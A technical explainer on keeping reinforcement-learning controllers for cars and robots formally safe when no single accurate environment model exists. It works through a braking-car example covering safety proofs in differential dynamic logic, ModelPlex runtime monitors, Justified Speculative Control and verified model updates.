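# Learning safely without a single accurate model of the environment

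## Safety proofs, and why one accurate model is often unavailable

Software called a *controller* runs cars, aircraft and robots by reading sensors and setting motors or brakes many times a second. The machine and its controller together form a controlled system, also called a cyber-physical system (CPS). For some controllers, engineers can prove mathematically that the machine will never do a particular harmful thing. Such a proof needs an *environment model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions, often a set of differential equations. The proof holds only for that model. Researchers working on safe learning without a single accurate model study how a system can correct its model from what it observes and still keep a formal guarantee.

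The harm to avoid enters the proof as a *safety property*, a condition that must hold at every moment, such as "the car has not reached the obstacle". The model usually takes the form of a *hybrid system*, in which a program's discrete decisions alternate with continuous physical motion: the program picks an acceleration, the car moves for a fraction of a second, the program picks again. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes the safety theorem for such a system in differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about hybrid systems. With the controller and the physics written out separately, it has the form

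init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe

The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, then *safe* holds after any number of rounds of control (*ctrl*) followed by motion (*plant*). The program KeYmaera X checks the proof step by step.

The weak point is *plant*, the continuous part of the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) observes that this part is often an assumption about how the world behaves, and that engineers derive the control part from that assumption and the safety property. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only if the world behaves like the model. Otherwise, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the real system is safe.

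### A car and an obstacle

In a simple example, a car drives along a straight road toward a stationary obstacle. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. Fulton and Platzer (2018) analyze this case in *Safe AI for CPS* with a disturbance added to the acceleration. Leaving out the disturbance keeps the algebra short.

A car that brakes at B from speed v travels v²/(2B) before it stops. It can therefore still stop in time as long as

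gap > v²/(2B)

This inequality is the *invariant* of the system: a condition that holds at the start, that every permitted step preserves, and that implies the safety property. The implication is immediate, because a gap larger than a non-negative number is larger than zero. Braking preserves the inequality because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. Acceleration needs a check beforehand. In T seconds the car covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, and from there it must still be able to stop. The controller may accelerate only if

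gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Engineers don't have to guess this condition. Platzer considers such requirements some of the most valuable results of a proof, because a sound proof cannot succeed until the engineer has found all of them.

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 52 m from the obstacle, with A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, and the engineers take B to be 6 m/s². Braking then requires a gap above 33.3 m, and accelerating requires one above 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47.0 m, so at 52 m the controller may do either.

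The proof leaves open which of the safe actions to take, and *reinforcement learning* can make that choice. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly tries actions, observes a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have led to high reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses the proof to determine which actions are safe and the learner to find which of those best serves the goal. A learner on its own needs no model, which is much of its appeal, but it comes with no guarantee about the final policy or about what it tries along the way. Any guarantee has to come from a model, because more experience cannot provide one. Platzer points out that a physical system has infinitely many states, so even an endless series of experiments could not try every action in every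 state.

### What accuracy means for a proof

Here, a model is *accurate* if it allows every response the real environment gives to the actions its controller permits. An accurate model can be imprecise. A model that allows any B from 4 to 8 is accurate for any car whose brakes fall in that range, while a model that fixes B at 6 is inaccurate for a car that brakes at 5.9.

Roboticists mostly measure model error differently. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulations differ from the world, defines the dynamics gap as the expected, or average, divergence between the simulated and the real next state. It adds that a policy trained in an inexact simulator can still work well in the real world if it is robust to the differences. That is reasonable for performance, but a model with a small average error can still make an occasional large one,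 and one large error at the wrong moment is enough to cause a crash. *Safe AI for CPS* argues that an engineer may not ignore a disturbance merely because its probability is 5%, since it may well occur on a long enough drive.

### Why the accurate model is missing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* gives two objections to writing a better model: detailed physical models are expensive to develop, and they are often intractable to verify. No algorithm can decide, for arbitrary control programs and differential equations, whether the safety theorem holds, so people build these proofs with a mixture of manual work and heuristics. Platzer's example is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose policy extends over half a trillion discretized regions of the state space. Checking it without some simplifying abstraction would have been infeasible. Engineers therefore deliberately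 verify simplified models, which accounts for part of the discrepancy between model and reality.

Models also become inaccurate because machines change. A motor's torque depends on its battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely include this. Wear alters stiffness and the play in the gears, and heat alters motors and sensors. *Physical AI* (2026) adds errors in mass, inertia and friction, and suggests a sensible test for all of these errors: replay the same sequence of commands in simulation and on the hardware, then compare the responses. The test finds only the error present on the day it is run, so it misses later changes, such as the added mass when passengers get in the next morning.

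Sensors and actuators also introduce errors. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues describe real noise as dependent on the machine's state and correlated over time. They also note that real motors lag behind their commands, and that manufacturers build in filters the user often cannot inspect. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch, reports much the same problems: noisy estimates of where the object is, simplified motors, and simplified contact between surfaces. In the braking example, a delay of a tenth of a second between the command and the brakes uses up 2 m of the gap at 20 m/s, which a proof would have to account for. Platzer holds that guarantees can survive such errors as long as they have a known bound, and he regards substantiating those bounds for sensors as the real challenge.

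Other people are even harder to model. The obstacle in the example stands still, but it might be a parked car whose driver is about to pull out. The laws of motion limit how that car can move, but they can't be used to predict what its driver intends. Simulators typically replace people with simplified agents that follow preset patterns, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. A model that allowed every physically possible movement would be accurate, but a controller that had to be safe against all of them would hardly ever let its vehicle pull away from the kerb.

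Even if all of that were solved and each model were accurate for its own environment, a single model would still not cover every environment a system meets. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* gives this as its central reason for abandoning the single model, because modern systems perform many subtasks in many environments and must cope with situations their designers did not anticipate. For example, a dry-road model and a wet-road model can each be correct for its own road, but nobody knows at design time which road the car will be on.

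### Measured departures

Recent work on racing and high-performance driving gives an idea of how large these errors can be, even when specialists model a particular car. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) reports a test of a real car at the Thunderhill West track. The researchers started a simulation from the car's actual state, fed it the driver's recorded inputs, and found that the simulated path differed from the real one by up to 45 cm. The simulation received no corrections along the way, so its errors could build up, and a controller that keeps measuring the car's position would do better. Still, a 45 cm error matters when the margin in a proof is smaller than that. The researchers also tried cruder models that ignored the friction circle, the limit on the total force a tyre can deliver in braking and cornering together. These models predicted a more mobile car than the full model did, which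 is a dangerous error.

A second case directly concerns B. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) models brake temperature because cold brake discs grip less. The test car started from standstill with cold discs, and a warm-up manoeuvre heated them. In the first two braking events after that, the model significantly overestimated the surface temperature. The paper attributes this to the simplifying assumption that heat flows between the parts of the brake at a constant conductance, which describes the early warming of a cold disc badly. The reported error is in temperature, not in braking distance. But if friction rises as the disc warms, a model that overestimates the disc's temperature will tend to overestimate B as well, and will do so at the start of the drive, when the system has observed least.

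Braking distance also depends on the road. In the simulations of *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how vehicles move, lower friction between tyre and road consistently lengthened the braking distance, and the differences grew with speed. The formula v²/(2B) gives the same pattern. The stopping distances for B = 4 and B = 8 differ by 6.25 m at 10 m/s and by 25 m at 20 m/s.

### Why driving the car is not enough

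If models mislead, one could do without them and simply test the car. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much testing that would take. Their simplest calculation assumes a car that never fails during the test. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ, and to claim the reliability R with confidence C one needs

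n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, more miles are needed. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80% statistical power, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet.

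A decade later, Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has nearly reached the smallest of these numbers. Its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Testing has now produced strong evidence about ordinary injuries. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and Clubic cites a study by an American insurers' institute that found 81% fewer per mile over 50 million miles.

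Clubic reports, however, that Waymo still has too few miles to treat fatal crashes separately. The failure-free formula doesn't apply as it stands either, because federal crash reports include a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after an oncoming car struck him. The robotaxi arguably did nothing wrong, but excluding such deaths would make the statistics depend on somebody's judgement about which deaths to count.

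Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without significant snow, so it supports a conclusion only about such streets. Testing therefore also relies on an assumption, that future roads will resemble past ones. The results also apply only to the software that drove those miles. Kalra and Paddock warned that verifying a change in performance would itself take many millions of miles. That is a problem for any manufacturer, and a much worse one for a system that keeps learning, because its behaviour changes as it drives.

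### Two simple answers that fail

Back to the car at 20 m/s, 52 m from the obstacle. Suppose now that the engineers cannot say in advance whether B is 4, 6 or 8 m/s². The two conditions give:

| B (m/s²) | Gap needed to brake | Gap needed to accelerate | Safe actions at 52 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 65.4 m | brake |
| 6 | 33.3 m | 47.0 m | brake or accelerate |
| 8 | 25 m | 37.8 m | brake or accelerate |

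One answer is to assume the worst case, B = 4, which means the car must brake at once. This is safe in all three cases, but in two of them accelerating would also have been safe. With B = 8, the car stops after 25 m, with 27 m to spare. One needless stop does little harm, but the same caution applies on every approach. The problem also gets worse as the engineers account for more dangerous conditions. If they add an icy road with B = 1, the stopping distance becomes 200 m, so the invariant is already false at 52 m and no proof covers the car.

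In straight-line braking, the worst case is easy to assume because a smaller B is always worse. During a lane change, however, *VehDyn* found that a car's turning rate and roll angle did not rise or fall steadily with friction, so an engineer cannot find the worst case for such a manoeuvre just by taking the lowest friction.

The other answer is to take the best guess, B = 6, which is both the middle value and the average. The safety proof is valid for B = 6, and the controller may accelerate because 52 m exceeds 47.0 m. Suppose it accelerates, but B is actually 4. After half a second the car has covered 10.25 m and is moving at 21 m/s, with 41.75 m left. It now needs 55.1 m to stop. Even if it brakes from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h.

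Both answers fix B before the car sets off, and neither uses the evidence about B that the car gathers every time it brakes.

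## Checking the model at run time and learning inside it

To use that evidence, the controller must compare what the car has just done with what the verified model allows. This check must be as trustworthy as the proof, because if it misses one assumption, it could approve a car that the proof doesn't cover. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from the proved formula and supplies a second proof that the check is correct. Fulton and Platzer then let a reinforcement learner choose freely among the actions that pass the check.

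### The safety formula, part by part

The formula

init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe

is the safety theorem from the previous section, written in *differential dynamic logic*, or dL for short. The arrow means "if … then". The semicolon puts control before motion, and the star repeats the pair any number of times, including none. Square brackets mean "after every run of the program inside". The logic also has angle brackets, ⟨ ⟩, which mean "after at least one run". Engineers use square brackets to prove that nothing bad can happen in the model, and angle brackets to check whether the model can account for something that did happen.

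"Every run" covers a great deal, because these programs deliberately leave choices open. For the braking car they are:

ctrl: (?(gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)); a := A) ∪ (a := −B)

plant: t := 0; {gap′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

The sign := gives a variable a value. A question mark tests a condition and abandons the run if the condition is false, and ∪ means that either of its two sides may run. So the car may always brake, but it may accelerate only after passing the test. The braces hold differential equations, in which a prime stands for a rate of change. The gap shrinks at speed v, the speed changes at rate a, and the clock t counts seconds. The conditions after the & sign must hold throughout the motion. Here they require that the car doesn't reverse and that the controller runs again within T seconds. The controller may run sooner, so one proof covers a controller that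 runs every half second and one that runs every tenth of a second.

With an invariant J, the prover does not have to follow the loop round by round. The central step is to show J → [ctrl; plant] J, a statement about a single round with arbitrary numbers. For the car, the prover can replace the differential equations with their solutions, which leaves only the arithmetic from the previous section.

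In KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, only a small core decides whether a proof step is valid. Platzer puts the core at under 2,000 lines of code. The rest of the program searches for proofs and can only submit steps to the core, so a bug in the search may make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Researchers have also checked the logic's rules in two independent provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

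### From a proved formula to arithmetic

The simplest thing to check while driving is the safety property, gap > 0. But this check fails only once the car has hit the obstacle, when it is too late to avoid the collision. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a program can stop at the first violation and let other code handle the problem.

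Checking the invariant instead is better but still not enough. Once gap > v²/(2B) is false, the proof no longer shows that braking will work. The inequality also relies on the model's value of B. With B = 6 m/s², a car at 21 m/s needs 36.75 m to stop, so it satisfies the inequality with 41.75 m left, but it cannot stop in that distance if its brakes deliver only 4 m/s². Mitsch and Platzer explain that an invariant describes what stays true while the *model* runs, not how the real system behaves.

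Their monitors therefore compare pairs of successive measurements. Let x stand for the measured values at one moment and x⁺ for those at the next. The question is whether some run of the model leads from x to x⁺, and dL can express it with angle brackets:

⟨(ctrl; plant)\*⟩ (x = x⁺)

If every pair of measurements so far has passed, the model has a run from each measurement to the next. Joined together, these runs form one long run that began in a state satisfying *init*, and the safety theorem covers every such run. This completes the correctness argument, which makes no assumption about what the real system is like inside.

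An onboard computer can do little with the formula as it stands, because it contains a loop, open choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover to simplify it in advance. The prover first replaces the loop with a single round, which is one of the ways the loop can run. It then turns ∪ into "or", tests into "and", and assignments into substitutions. It replaces each differential equation with its solution and the claim that the solution gives the new values after some duration within the permitted limits. Where possible, the prover eliminates "there is a number such that …" by substituting the measured value for the unknown number. Otherwise it uses quantifier elimination, a procedure that finds an equivalent formula without the unknown number.

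The remaining formula, which contains only arithmetic on x and x⁺, is the monitor. It is the part of the proof that the prover could not finish, because it is not true for all numbers. The car instead checks it during the drive, using the numbers it has just measured. Evaluating such a formula for given numbers takes time proportional to its length, whereas deciding whether it holds for *all* numbers can take time that grows doubly exponentially with its length. Because computers round, the implementation replaces each number with a small interval that is certain to contain it.

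### Both monitors for the braking car

The *controller monitor* checks a proposed action before it reaches the engine or the brakes, and it comes from *ctrl* alone. For the car it passes if

(a_post = A and gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)) or a_post = −B

where a_post is the acceleration the controller has chosen. It also requires gap_post = gap and v_post = v, since software cannot move the car by making a decision. Fulton and Platzer write out a version with a disturbance in *Safe AI for CPS*. They also demand in the braking case that the gap exceed the stopping distance.

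The *model monitor* covers a whole round, including the motion. After the car has braked for time t, with t between 0 and T, it requires

v_post = v − Bt and gap_post = gap − vt + Bt²/2

and after the car has accelerated for time t it requires

v_post = v + At and gap_post = gap − vt − At²/2

In both cases v_post may not be negative, and an acceleration must also have passed the controller's test.

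Suppose the car from before, at 20 m/s and 52 m from the obstacle, brakes for half a second. With B = 6, the model gives a speed of 17 m/s and a distance of 42.75 m to the obstacle. If the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the measurements are 18 m/s and 42.5 m, and the monitor's check fails at once. The car now needs 40.5 m to stop, so if it keeps braking it will stop with 2 m to spare.

Suppose instead that the car accelerates first, which the controller monitor permits. The error in B has no effect during that half second, so the car reaches 21 m/s with 41.75 m left, as the model predicts, and the model monitor raises no alarm. The car then brakes. Half a second later it is moving at 19 m/s where the model predicted 18, and the model monitor raises an alarm. The obstacle is now 31.75 m away and the car needs 45.1 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though the monitor caught the error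 in the first half second that it affected the car's motion.

Because a model monitor can be too late, Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*. Before an action takes effect, this monitor checks that the invariant will still hold at the end of the next control cycle, even if the motion departs from the model by up to a known amount. They write that no guarantee is possible without a known bound, because a system that may deviate without limit between two measurements is unsafe.

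A bound on the model's error does not protect this car, though. Suppose the engineers allow for an error of 2 m/s² in the acceleration. In the worst case the car reaches 22 m/s with 41.5 m left. The invariant for B = 6 requires 40.3 m, so the prediction monitor also allows the car to accelerate. The monitor checks only one cycle ahead and relies on the model's B for the rest of the stop. The proof itself has to account for brakes that are weak all the way to the obstacle. *Safe AI for CPS* does this with an invariant of the form gap > v²/(2(B − d)), where d is the largest disturbance. With B = 6 and d = 2, this is the condition for B = 4, the worst case from the previous section, which makes the car stop needlessly.

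### What happens after an alarm

In Mitsch and Platzer's design, a failed monitor hands control to a *fallback*, an action proved safe. Their later paper proves when this works. If the controller monitor fails, the repair is complete because the system discards the bad action before it has any physical effect. If the model monitor fails, the motion it checks has already happened, and Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if the motion under the fallback follows the model. For the car, the fallback is braking, but the model has the brake's strength wrong. Braking is still sensible, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will be enough. The 2016 paper treats frequent alarms of this kind as a sign that the model needs revising.

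Translating the verified formula into the program that runs on the machine could also introduce software errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by producing executable code for the controller and its monitors through a chain of proofs in three theorem provers. The team tested the result on commodity robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check while the robot drives.

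### False alarms and noisy sensors

A monitor is *exact* if it passes every change of state the model allows and no others. ModelPlex produces an exact monitor when each simplification step gives an equivalent formula. Some steps give a stricter formula instead, which makes the monitor *conservative*. Whatever it passes still fits the model, but it also rejects some changes that fit, and these rejections are false alarms. Replacing the loop with a single round can cause them. For example, if a reading goes missing, the car may accelerate for one cycle and brake for the next before the monitor runs again. The model allows this, but no single round can produce the combined change. If the fallback is braking, a false alarm makes the car stop needlessly. False alarms do more harm in methods that discard a model after an alarm, since they may discard the accurate one.

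Sensors are the more common cause. On a real car, v_post = v − Bt will hardly ever hold to the last decimal place, so a monitor for an idealised model would sound constantly. The remedy is to write the expected errors into the model. Mitsch and Platzer show this for a water tank that must never overflow. The controller sets an inflow f at least once every ε seconds. If x is the water level and m the maximum, it must keep

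f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Now let the level sensor be wrong by up to u, let the real flow exceed the commanded one by up to a factor d, and let the controller's clock run slow by up to a fraction c. The condition becomes

f ≤ (m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

where x_s is the measured level. The controller fills more cautiously, and in return the monitor accepts every measurement that errors of this size could explain.

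Sensor error also affects control and monitoring differently, as the 2018 paper shows. Suppose a speed sensor is wrong by at most Δ. The controller has to choose an action that is safe for *every* true speed within Δ of the reading. The monitor passes if the model can connect *some* true speeds within Δ of the two readings. This weaker test is enough because the controller has already allowed for every possible speed. The monitor allows for error in motors and brakes in a similar way. If the real deceleration may differ from B by up to d, the monitor accepts any v_post between v − (B + d)t and v − (B − d)t.

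Such a monitor can miss slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer consider an aircraft that measures the speed of another, which their model assumes is constant. The true speed is initially 0.5 and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, so two successive readings can differ by 0.2 even when the speed has not changed. In their example, the speed starts to change at step six. The monitor accepts the readings at steps six and seven because neither differs from the previous one by more than 0.2, and it raises the alarm only at step eight. In general, a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a change of up to 2Δ(n + 1) in the true value over n steps, where Δ is the sensor's maximum error. With Δ = 0.1 and ten steps, that is 2.2, more than four times the initial speed.

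They keep a running estimate of the speed. Suppose the first reading is 0.55, which puts the true speed between 0.45 and 0.65, and the second is 0.45, which puts it between 0.35 and 0.55. A constant speed must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the next reading must fall between 0.35 and 0.65. The simpler monitor would have accepted readings as low as 0.25. The estimator stores only the two ends of the range, so the car doesn't need to keep old measurements. The range can shrink but never widens.

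Mitsch and Platzer also measured how often monitors err when sensors are noisy, by running simulations with random disturbances and comparing the alarms with what had happened. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. For the water tank with a noisy sensor, recall was 0.93, so about 7% of the good steps set off a false alarm. Precision was 0.94, so 6% of the steps without an alarm should have had one. For a train controller, recall was 0.98 and precision was 1. Undetected deviations need not be dangerous, because the theorem still guarantees the invariant as long as the controller keeps its margin and no reading is wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, software that compares several sensors and corrects outliers, to meet that last condition.

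Noise also makes the monitors larger. For a ground robot that avoids collisions, the monitor that accounts for sensor error grew to 10,980 operators, and quantifier elimination took about 19 minutes. That work happens before the robot moves, but an engineer can no longer check a formula of this size by eye.

### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer call their combination of monitors and learner Justified Speculative Control, or JSC. It works with any learner that offers two functions: *choose*, which picks an action from a given set, and *update*, which adjusts the learner once the result is in. The published listing has thirteen lines. In words:

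1. Line 1 takes in the initial state, the learning problem (states, actions, rewards and environment), the learner's two functions, a test for the end of an episode, and the two monitors.
2. Lines 2 and 3 set both the previous and the current state to the initial state and the last action to "do nothing". Nothing has changed yet, so the model monitor passes.
3. Line 4 repeats everything below until the episode ends.
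4. Line 5 runs the model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the current state.
5. Line 6 applies if the monitor passed. The learner chooses, but only from the actions that the controller monitor permits.
6. Lines 7 and 8 apply if it failed. The learner chooses from all actions.
7. Lines 9 and 10 store the current state as the previous one, carry out the action and read off the new state.
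8. Line 11 gives the result to the learner, and lines 12 and 13 close the loop and the program.

As printed, the listing never replaces "do nothing" with the action the car has just taken. The mathematical definition in the same paper does, and the method needs it. According to that definition, the learner may take action u in state sᵢ if

CM(u, sᵢ) or not MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

where CM is the controller monitor and MM the model monitor. The name of the method comes from the second half of this condition. An action without a proof is speculation, and Fulton and Platzer consider it justified once the monitor has shown that the proof's model is wrong.

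Their theorem concerns the first half. If the prover has established the safety formula and the model is accurate in the sense defined earlier, every state the learner reaches is safe. The argument again uses the invariant. The initial state satisfies it, the controller monitor admits only actions that the safety proof covers, and if the model is accurate, no response from the environment can break it. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the guarantee holds even if the learner performs badly. The result covers both training and the finished policy, although the policy also needs a fallback known to be safe. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the complete state, so it doesn't cover the treatment of noisy sensors above.

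Later work groups JSC with several other methods of this kind. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the general problem of giving a learner formal guarantees formally constrained reinforcement learning. Line 6 acts as what researchers call a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces a learner's unsafe actions. Mitsch and Platzer object to shields built on purely discrete models because such shields give no guarantee about the resulting continuous motion.

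The theorem does not cover lines 7 and 8, which can lift restrictions that are still needed. In the earlier example, the car brakes for half a second and measures its speed as 18 m/s, where the model gives 17. It has 42.5 m left and will avoid the obstacle only if it keeps braking. A failed monitor would make it brake in Mitsch and Platzer's design, but in JSC the same failure lifts every restriction, so the learner may accelerate. Fulton and Platzer reason that a wrong model gives no grounds for forbidding anything, and such a model might indeed forbid the one action that would help. But here the measurement contradicts only the value of B, and JSC drops the rest of the model too.

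False alarms are also more serious in JSC than with a braking fallback, where they make the car more cautious. In JSC, a false alarm frees the learner from its constraints even though the model is accurate, and the learner may then crash. Fulton and Platzer therefore claim only that the proof carries over to environments in which the model monitor never fails. If the model is accurate, an exact monitor never fails, but a conservative one still can.

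Fulton and Platzer also propose a variant, JSCQ, to guide the learner when the environment departs from the model. It turns the model monitor's yes-or-no test into a number, the distance between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. While the monitor fails, the learner earns reward for making this distance small, which steers it back towards states the model describes. For the braking car, part of that distance would be the difference between v_post and v − Bt. They describe this as a best-effort measure, and it carries no guarantee. A small prediction error doesn't ensure safety, because the car may return to states the model describes well but arrive too fast and too close to stop. The theorem doesn't cover a run in which the invariant has already failed.

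### Cruise-control simulations

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC in a small simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The follower can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. It learns by plain Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total future reward for each pair of state and action, with later rewards counting for less. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from all 12,848 initial states in which a crash was avoidable and sorted the outcomes. They called a run "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost the lead car, and "fell behind" if it braked so often that it lost the lead car.

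| Training steps | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, since the model is accurate in this experiment, and they confirm that the implementation works. However, the JSC policy lost the lead car from 98% of the initial states after 1,000 steps, and from 96% after 100 times as much training. The paper's text claims that JSC met "significantly fewer fall-behind states" than ordinary Q-learning, but its table shows nearly six times as many. JSC does have more steady runs, 289 against 42 after 1,000 steps, and these are the only possible support for the claim that it learns more efficiently.

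Even that comparison is weak evidence. Ordinary Q-learning still crashed from 82% of the initial states after 100,000 steps, hardly better than after 1,000, so it had barely learned the task. A controller that only increased its distance would also have had zero crashes, and the authors note that their safety model permits such a controller. The proof rules out crashes but doesn't help the learner keep up, and this learner mostly failed to do so.

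A second experiment made the model inaccurate by adding faults to the simulation. At each step, there was a 5% chance that the cars would move two units closer together, which the model doesn't allow. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, JSC policies now crashed from 3, 7 and 5 initial states, respectively, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. The authors attribute all the JSC crashes to the added faults.

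They then increased the perturbation and compared JSC with JSCQ, the variant that rewards a return to modelled states:

| Perturbation | Crashing states, JSC | Crashing states, JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

JSCQ did better each time, but only by one, two and seven states out of thousands, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much of this is chance. The authors call their experiments preliminary. Both versions crashed surprisingly rarely, given that the theorem doesn't guarantee safety here. One likely reason is that they were cautious, as in the earlier results. At 5%, JSC still fell behind from more than 12,300 initial states at every length of training, and a shift of two units is unlikely to make a follower that far back crash. The simulation applied the same shift repeatedly, and neither version ever added it to the model.

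## Changing a model together with its safety proof

An engineer could add one term to the model to account for the repeated shift in those simulations. But the safety theorem and both monitors apply only to the old model, so the new one would have no safety proof. Fulton and Platzer therefore change the model and its proof in a single operation, the *verification-preserving model update*.

### What goes in and what comes out

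In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer define the update as a pair of functions. One turns a safety formula φ into a new formula, and the other turns a proof of φ into a proof of the new formula. Here φ stands for the whole statement init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe, so an update may alter the starting condition, the controller or the equations. A year later, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer merged the pair into one function:

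(φ, e) ↦ (ψ, f), where e proves φ and f proves ψ

The letters e and f stand for *proof scripts*, programs that KeYmaera X runs to build a proof. Engineers write them in a language called Bellerophon. For the braking car, the script has three commands:

implyR(1); loop(gap > v²/(2B), 1); onAll(master)

The command *implyR* moves the starting condition into the list of assumptions. With *loop*, the engineer supplies the invariant, and the prover splits the task into three goals, one for each condition an invariant must meet. The last command runs the prover's automatic search on all three goals. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes how KeYmaera X also records the steps of an interactive proof as a script, so engineers don't always have to type one.

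KeYmaera X checks the new script like any other proof, so nobody has to trust the software that computes the update. A bug in that software can only make the script fail.

The definition is weaker than its name suggests. It requires f to prove ψ but doesn't restrict how ψ relates to φ. An update that replaced the starting condition with "v > 0 and v < 0" would meet the definition, because no state satisfies that condition and the theorem would be trivially true. Fulton and Platzer clearly intend the update to keep the original safety property, but an engineer has to check that it does and that the car can start in a state the theorem covers.

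*A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) automates part of this check. The method tracks which assumptions a finished proof used. If the safety property follows from constraints that the program never influences, the model is flawed. For example, an engineer might mistakenly include gap > 0 among the conditions that must hold throughout the motion. The car then cannot crash in the model, so the proof succeeds for any controller.

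A valid proof also isn't evidence that the new equations are accurate. KeYmaera X can prove the car safe for B = 12 as easily as for B = 6.

### Equations from data, controllers from equations

Fulton and Platzer base most of their updates on the earlier distinction between the assumed equations and the controller that engineers derive from them. The update infers the equations from measurements, and a later measurement may refute them. It then deduces the controller and the proof from those equations. Once the engineers have settled on a braking strength, they can use algebra to calculate how large the gap must be before the car may accelerate, and they would learn nothing further about it from more driving.

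Many engineers would refit the model but keep the old controller. Suppose the car's brakes turn out to deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6. The engineers correct the braking action to a := −4 but leave the *guard*, the test in front of the accelerating action, as it was for B = 6. At 20 m/s and 52 m, the old guard still permits acceleration, and the car crashes as before. The controller monitor raises no alarm because it uses the old guard. The model monitor would have raised one under the old model, but with the corrected model it predicts the motion accurately all the way to the crash.

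An attempt to prove the refitted model safe would have exposed the problem. The old invariant is gap > v²/12. While the car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks at rate v but v²/12 shrinks at only 2v/3, so the margin shrinks at v/3. At 20 m/s with 34 m left, the invariant holds. After half a second of braking, the car is moving at 18 m/s with 24.5 m left, but the invariant requires more than 27 m. The proof script would stop at the goal "one round preserves the invariant" because that goal is false.

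If the brakes had turned out stronger than expected, at 8 m/s², keeping the old controller would have been safe, but the car would have waited for a gap of 47.0 m before accelerating when 37.8 m would have been enough.

### The published library

The 2019 paper presents five updates as a sample of what is possible:

| Update | Equations | Controller | Proof script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantiate a parameter | A number replaces a symbol | The same number in actions and guards | The same number in the invariant |
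| Replace worst-case bounds with approximations | No change | Tighter bounds in the guards | An extra step on each branch, showing that the approximation is a true bound |
| Add a disturbance | A noise term | Guards that allow for the noise | An invariant that allows for the noise |
| Make a static obstacle move | New equations for the obstacle | Separation from its whole path | Facts about the path, ahead of the steps about motion |
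| Learn linear dynamics | A search finds them in data | New, from the solutions of the equations | New |

#### Putting in a number

The braking car's theorem holds for every positive B, but an onboard computer cannot evaluate v²/(2B) until B has a value. Once measurements supply one, say 6, the update substitutes it everywhere:

- starting condition and invariant: gap > v²/12
- braking: a := −6
- guard for accelerating: gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/12
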